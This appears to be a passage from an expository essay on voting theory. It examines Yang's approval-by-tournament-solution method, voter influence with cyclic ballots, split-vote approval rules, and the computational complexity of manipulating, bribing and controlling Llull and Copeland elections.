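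The earlier example of nine members in three groups shows the advantage. Two groups submitted cyclic ballots and the third submitted bac, and pooling the three ballots produced a cycle. If each group instead approves its winners, b wins with 3 approvals to 2 each for a and c. b is also the Condorcet winner among all nine members. The method works here because the members of the two cyclic groups were evenly divided, so it was right to let the third group decide.

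This method doesn't always work. When the same nine members sat in different groups, the group votes were abc, abc and bca, and a wins by 2 to 1 in either order. The groups left out their margins, and no way of counting the three ballots can recover them.

### Voters with rankings get only one approval

Yang presents the method as an extension of approval voting, but for voters with rankings it is the same as plurality voting, because all three solutions approve only the top candidate of a ranking. A voter who likes her first two choices almost equally can't approve both.

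This matters because cyclic ballots seem to be rare when there are only a few well-known candidates. In such an election, Yang's method would almost always elect the plurality winner, with all of plurality's faults. Suppose that four voters have the ranking abc, three have bca, and two have cba. Candidate a wins with 4 approvals, although b and c would each beat a by 5 to 4 in a two-way vote. Yang's axioms don't rule this out, since plurality voting is consistent, monotonic and Pareto optimal.

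Every tournament divides into an ordered series of blocks, where each candidate beats everyone in the later blocks, a fact that Yang uses in a proof. The first block is the top cycle. One repair would be to let voters approve as many blocks as they like, starting from the top. In a ranking, each block is a single candidate, so voters with rankings would have ordinary approval voting. A voter with a cycle would only have to approve all of its members or none. Each voter would have to make one extra decision, and the repair wouldn't help someone with Yang's four-candidate ballot, where all the candidates are in one block.

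A single slip can also cancel a ballot that approves the voter's whole top cycle. Suppose a person orders 102 options consistently, except that she mistakenly prefers the last to the first. Her top cycle contains all 102, because a chain of wins leads from the last option to every other. Approving all of them has the same effect as not voting, and it results from one wrong answer out of 5,151. The Copeland set works much better here, since it contains only her first two options. The uncovered set contains those two and also the last, because the last beats the first, which beats all the others.

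Slips like this would be common on long ballots. If a voter has a firm ranking of 20 candidates and gets 5 per cent of the comparisons wrong, her favourite beats all 19 others only 38 per cent of the time. If her favourite loses even once, the ballot usually approves several candidates or a single different one.

### Do cyclic voters get more influence?

If a cyclic ballot approves three candidates and a ranking approves one, the cyclic voter seems to have three votes. Dehez and Ginsburgh make this objection to approval voting in general, saying that voters who list several candidates carry more weight and that this violates "one person, one vote".

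Fishburn and Brams (1981), in *Efficacy, power and equity under approval voting*, measure a ballot's influence by how much it raises the chance that one of its approved candidates wins. In a large electorate, a single ballot matters only when candidates are almost tied for first place, and a close race among three is much rarer than one between two. The ballot can affect a close race between two candidates only if it approves one and not the other. With $m$ candidates and $k$ approvals, the number of such pairs is

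$$k(m-k)$$

Fishburn and Brams assume that the other voters are equally likely to approve any set of candidates except none or all of them, so every pair of candidates is equally likely to be close. A ballot's influence is then proportional to the number of pairs in which it approves one candidate but not the other. Its influence is greatest when it approves half the candidates and zero when it approves all of them.

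With three candidates, a tournament solution has to treat the members of a cycle alike, so it approves all three. A cyclic voter therefore has no influence under Yang's method, as Condorcet recommended.

With four candidates, the result depends on the solution. A ballot that breaks a tie may also break it the wrong way, by helping a candidate whom the voter likes less. The table counts both kinds of pair for Yang's ballot, and compares it with a ranking:

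| Ballot | Approved candidates | Pairs it can decide | As the voter prefers | Against her preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ranking | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Yang's, Copeland set | b, c | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Yang's, uncovered set | a, b, c | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Yang's, top cycle | a, b, c, d | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the Copeland set, the cyclic voter has a third more influence than a voter with a ranking, but part of that influence hurts her. If a and b are tied, her ballot elects b, although she prefers a. Once we subtract that pair, she is worse off than the voter with a ranking under all three solutions.

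Approving the top cycle never decides a pair against the voter's preference, because she prefers each of its members to every candidate outside it. It can also let her decide more pairs than a voter with a ranking can. With 20 candidates and a top cycle of three, she can decide 51 pairs, while a voter with a ranking can decide 19. If a ballot has no clear favourite, its top cycle has at least three members, so this advantage can arise only with at least five candidates.

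Counting all 51 pairs overstates her advantage if most of the 20 candidates have no chance of winning. Fishburn and Brams leave such candidates out of their calculation. If only two candidates could win, the most any voter can do is help one of them against the other, and approving more candidates only makes a sincere ballot more likely to do that.

The advantage is still hard to defend, because voters who rank the candidates can get it only by lying. Someone who ranks 20 candidates and likes her first three about equally could report a cycle among those three, and her ballot would then approve all of them.

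### Splitting one vote among the approved candidates

Dehez and Ginsburgh study a version of approval voting that gives each voter a single vote and divides it equally, so that a voter who approves three candidates gives each a third. They prove that this is the only scoring rule with four properties:

- The scores add up to the number of voters.
- The rule treats all candidates alike.
- A candidate whom nobody approves scores zero.
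- If we combine two sets of ballots, the scores add up.

Splitting can change the ranking of the candidates. In one of their examples, six voters give four candidates 2, 3, 4 and 3 approvals. After splitting, the scores are 1.50, 1.33, 1.83 and 1.33, so the first candidate rises from last place to second.

Under Yang's method, splitting a cyclic voter's vote among the candidates she approves would remove her advantage. If many voters split their votes, a ballot that gives each of its $k$ approved candidates $1/k$ of a vote has roughly $1/k$ of the usual chance of deciding a close pair. With $m$ candidates, its influence is then proportional to $m-k$ instead of $k(m-k)$. For example, with 20 candidates, a voter who approves three would have an influence of 17, compared with 19 for a voter with a ranking. A cyclic voter would always have less influence than a voter with a ranking, but only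 slightly less if her cycle is short and there are many candidates.

If each ballot approves its top cycle, splitting the vote among the approved candidates satisfies all three of Yang's axioms. Scores add up across districts. If a voter moves a candidate up, that candidate's share of her vote changes at least as favourably as any rival's. A candidate whom everyone prefers to b gets at least as large a share as b on every ballot.

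The Copeland set still has this problem when votes are split. In the example with ten voters, the three who change their minds about a would each give half a vote to b and half to d. Candidate b would then beat a by 4.5 to 4, so a would still lose the election because those three voters changed their minds.

Dehez and Ginsburgh point out that in ordinary approval voting, splitting also gives voters a reason to approve fewer candidates, because each extra name takes support from the others. A cyclic voter can't respond in this way, since the tournament solution determines how many candidates she approves. She would therefore lose influence simply because her cycle is long.

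*Size approval voting* (Alcalde-Unzu and Vorsatz, 2009) studies all the rules under which an approval from a longer list never counts for more than one from a shorter list. These include ordinary approval voting and splitting. But once there are five candidates, none of these rules can give all voters equal influence by Fishburn and Brams's measure. Each approval on a list of three would have to count for two thirds of a vote, and each approval on a list of four for a full vote, so the weight would have to rise as the list got longer. No weight can give any influence to a ballot that approves everyone, as every cyclic ballot does when there are only three candidates.

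## How cyclic ballots change the difficulty of manipulating an election

A voter manipulates the election if she reports a false cycle so that her ballot approves three candidates instead of one. Voters can manipulate every reasonable voting rule in some situations, so computer scientists study how hard it is to work out a successful manipulation. *AI's War on Manipulation* (Faliszewski and Procaccia, 2010) reviews more than two decades of this work. In one of its examples, so many people vote tactically that the least popular option wins.

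A problem usually counts as easy if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the election. If the power is three, an election ten times as large takes about a thousand times as long. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and finding one would give fast algorithms for thousands of other well-known problems. If a strategist's problem is NP-hard, the hope is that she will not try to solve it.

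### Ballots as tables

*Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Constructive Control* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues, 2009) studies these problems for "rational" voters, who submit rankings, and "irrational" voters, who submit a preference table, also called a tournament.

They allowed such voters partly because people and software agents may compare candidates on several criteria, and because some votes are cast by groups. There was also a precedent in the work of Ramon Llull, a thirteenth-century Catalan mystic, whose method for electing abbesses and bishops let a voter prefer c to d, d to e, and e to c.

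Llull's rule and Copeland's both elect the candidate with the highest Copeland score, but they score ties between two candidates differently. Llull's rule gives each tied candidate a full point, the same as for a win. Most modern versions of Copeland's rule give each half a point, and some give nothing.

### Paying for one comparison at a time

Suppose a strategist can pay voters to change their ballots, and each reversed comparison costs the same. Faliszewski and colleagues call this microbribery. Here is an example with 21 voters, of whom ten have the ranking bca, ten have cab and one has cba:

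| Pair | Result | Reversals needed to change the winner |
|---|---|---|
| a or c | c, 21–0 | 11 |
| b or c | c, 11–10 | 1 |
| a or b | b, 11–10 | 1 |

Candidate c has 2 points, b has 1 and a has none. The strategist wants a to finish at least joint first. Changing the winner of a pair moves one point from the old winner to the new one, so she can plan as if she were sending points through pipes:

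1. She chooses a target score for a, say 1 point.
2. She draws a pipe from the winner of each pair to the loser. It can carry one point, and its price is the number of reversals in the table.
3. She looks for the cheapest way to move points so that a has the target score and nobody has more.
4. She repeats this for every other possible score and takes the cheapest plan.

With a target of 1 point, c has to lose a point and a has to gain one. Moving the point from c to a directly takes 11 reversals, but moving it from c to b and then from b to a takes only two. A target of 2 points would take 12 reversals, so the best plan is to make b beat c and a beat b. All three candidates then tie with one point each, although every voter prefers c to a.

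Well-known network-flow algorithms carry out the third step in polynomial time for any number of candidates. They can treat each pair of candidates separately because a table allows any combination of answers. In the example, the strategist can buy both reversals from the voter with the ranking cba, who then prefers b to c, c to a, and a to b.

If ballots had to be rankings, two reversals would not be enough. The voter with cba could change to abc, but that would also reverse her preference for c over a. This third reversal does no harm here because c beats a easily. In a closer election it might change the result between a and c, and the strategist would have to consider such side effects on every ballot at once.

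*Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues, 2008), a longer version of the same paper, proves that this method works for tables whenever the number of voters is odd. It also adapts the method to even numbers of voters when a tie is worth nothing or a full point. Preventing a particular candidate from winning is easy whatever a tie is worth. The problem has no exact counterpart for rankings, because reversing one comparison in a ranking often produces something that isn't a ranking.

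### Paying for whole voters

The advantage disappears if the strategist pays a fixed price for each voter and can rewrite the whole ballot. In the example, bribing one voter is enough whether the ballots are rankings or tables. Faliszewski and colleagues prove that this kind of bribery is NP-hard for both, whatever a tie is worth and whether the strategist wants to elect a candidate or defeat one.

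The difficulty lies in choosing which voters to pay. Suppose a strategist's favourite candidate, p, loses to each of 30 rivals by one vote, and she can afford to pay ten voters. For p to beat a rival, she has to pay a voter who prefers that rival to p. If each useful voter prefers only three of the 30 to p, she needs ten voters whose sets of three cover all the rivals without overlapping. Finding them is a well-known NP-hard problem called exact cover. Once she has chosen the voters, she only needs them to prefer p to everyone else, which they can do with either a ranking or a table.

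### Voters who coordinate

A coalition of tactical voters only has to decide which ballots to submit, whereas a briber also has to choose whom to pay. Suppose that under Llull's rule p will finish with 3 points. Rivals a, b and c each have 2 points from their other comparisons, and the other voters are tied on each pair among these three rivals, so a single tactical voter decides all three pairs. If she submits a ranking, whichever rival she puts highest gets 2 more points and beats p by 4 to 3. If she submits a cycle, each rival gets 1 more point and all three tie with p.

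Three tactical voters could achieve the same result with the rankings abc, bca and cab. Tables help a coalition most when it is too small, or its members' voting weights are too uneven, to get the results it needs with rankings.

Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra (2015) prove in *Complexity of Manipulative Actions When Voting with Ties* that Llull's rule is easy to manipulate when ballots are pairwise preference tables, even if votes have different weights. Every member of the coalition ranks the coalition's preferred candidate, p, above each rival, which fixes p's score. The members then vote alike on every other pair, so they either decide that pair's result or cannot change it. A flow algorithm checks whether they can distribute the points so that no rival has more than p.

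This table compares the results for Llull's and Copeland's rules when the coalition wants p to finish at least joint first:

| Coalition | Value of a tie | Rankings | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 0 or 1 | NP-hard | easy |
| Equal votes | 1/2 | no proof either way by 2015 | easy |
| Equal votes | anything else | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Weighted votes, any number of candidates | 1 | NP-hard | easy |
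| Weighted votes, three candidates | 1 | easy | easy |
| Weighted votes, three candidates | less than 1 | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The problem in the last row is hard because the coalition may need a and b to tie exactly, so it has to divide its members into two camps with the right total weights. That division is itself an NP-hard problem and has nothing to do with cycles. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra show that letting members leave ties in their tables changes none of the results for weighted votes.

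### Adding and removing voters or candidates

An organiser may also try to change the result by adding or deleting voters or candidates. Allowing voters to submit preference tables can't make this problem easier in general, because the organiser can't choose how they vote. Every election with rankings is also an election with tables, so the hard cases remain. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra make the same observation about ballots with ties.

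Ballots that are tables of pairwise preferences, which can be cyclic, can make it harder for an organiser to work out how to manipulate an election. Under Copeland's rule with ties worth nothing or a full point, an organiser facing a small, fixed number of voters who submit rankings can easily work out how to change the result by changing the field of candidates. *Copeland Voting Fully Resists Constructive Control* (2007) reports that when voters submit tables instead, the versions of this problem that are hard in general stay hard even with two voters. Two tables can produce any pattern of wins and ties between candidates, whereas a few rankings can produce only some patterns.

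Yang compares approval by tournament solution with plurality and ordinary approval voting. The last column is the same for the top cycle, the uncovered set and the Copeland set:

| What the organiser does | Plurality | Ordinary approval | Approval by tournament solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds or deletes voters to elect someone | easy | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Adds or deletes voters to defeat someone | easy | easy | easy |
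| Adds candidates to elect someone | NP-hard | impossible | NP-hard |
| Deletes candidates to elect someone | NP-hard | easy | NP-hard |
| Adds candidates to defeat someone | NP-hard | easy | NP-hard |
| Deletes candidates to defeat someone | NP-hard | impossible | NP-hard |

If additions and deletions count separately, Yang's method is hard to influence in six of the eight ways, compared with four for plurality and two for ordinary approval. Cycles do not cause the difficulty in the four rows about candidates, since the method is the same as plurality when every voter has a ranking.

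Cyclic ballots do cause the difference in the first row. Under plurality, an organiser deleting voters only has to remove enough supporters of each stronger rival. A ballot with three candidates in a cycle at the top approves all three, so deleting it can take a vote from three rivals at once. Choosing which ballots to delete is then the exact-cover puzzle again.

Defeating a candidate is easier because the organiser can consider one rival at a time. To help a rival overtake the candidate, she deletes ballots that approve the candidate but not the rival.

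### Reversing comparisons under Yang's method

Yang also studies a strategist who reverses individual comparisons. Electing a favourite is NP-hard with the Copeland set, but defeating a candidate is easy. Both problems are W[2]-hard with the uncovered set, which roughly means they are probably hard even when the strategist can make only a few reversals, because each extra reversal greatly increases the number of combinations to consider.

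Only one of the two problems is easy for the top cycle, though Yang lists both as easy. Reversing a single preference can bring p into a ballot's top cycle, but it may bring in other candidates too. For example, if a ballot ranks the candidates t, a, b, p, c and is changed so that p beats t, its top cycle becomes t, a, b and p. The favourite, p, gains an approval relative to c, but not relative to a or b, which gain one too.

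Suppose many rivals are each one approval ahead of p, and only three of them rank below p on each useful ballot. If enough minor candidates rank between p and the rivals above, bringing p into a ballot's top cycle without those rivals takes more reversals than the strategist can make. She must then find ballots whose sets of three cover all the rivals, and make one reversal on each. This is the exact cover problem, so electing a favourite is NP-hard for the top cycle as well.

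Defeating a candidate is still easy under the top cycle, but Yang's proof wrongly assumes that one reversal can't reduce a candidate's lead over a rival by two approvals. Swapping a and b on the ranking abc reduces a's lead over b by two, because a loses the ballot's approval and b gains it. A correct method can find the smallest useful changes on each ballot separately and then combine them.

Yang left open two questions that nobody appears to have settled. One is whether the top cycle is the smallest tournament solution that treats candidates alike and meets the two monotonicity conditions from the previous section. The other is whether the two problems for the uncovered set are NP-hard, which their W[2]-hardness doesn't imply.

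*Refining Tournament Solutions via Margin of Victory* (Brill, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Suksompong, 2019) answers part of the second question for a single tournament. A strategist can bring any of $n$ candidates into the uncovered set by reversing at most about $\log_2 n$ pairwise comparisons, or five for 20 candidates. Trying every set of that size takes longer than polynomial time, but much less time than experts expect an NP-hard problem to need. If Yang's problems are NP-hard, the difficulty therefore probably comes from having many ballots. When some comparisons count as harder to reverse than others, the problem is NP-hard even for one tournament.

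### How much protection hardness gives

A problem can be NP-hard even if only some of its cases are difficult, so most real elections may still be easy to manipulate. With a handful of candidates and all votes counting equally, a computer can usually try every kind of change that matters. Faliszewski and colleagues agree that it is interesting to study how often simple methods succeed, but they consider the existing results too limited and worst-case hardness the natural place to start. They built their own hard cases carefully, with many rivals who each beat the favourite by a single vote.

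A bribery problem that is easy to solve can also help an honest organiser. The smallest successful bribe is the minimum number of changed judgments that would alter the result, so it shows how secure a victory is. Brill and colleagues call this number the margin of victory and use it to distinguish between candidates whom a tournament solution treats as equal winners. *Margin of Victory for Weighted Tournament Solutions* (2024) extends the idea to tournaments that also record the size of each win.

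The results for tables are little evidence of whether real voters would submit cyclic ballots on purpose, because they apply to a strategist who knows everyone else's ballot in an election that accepts cycles. A voter in a large election rarely knows which pairs are close enough for a false cycle to help. A party official who computes a group vote may know more, and can change one comparison without making the rest of the ballot fit a ranking.
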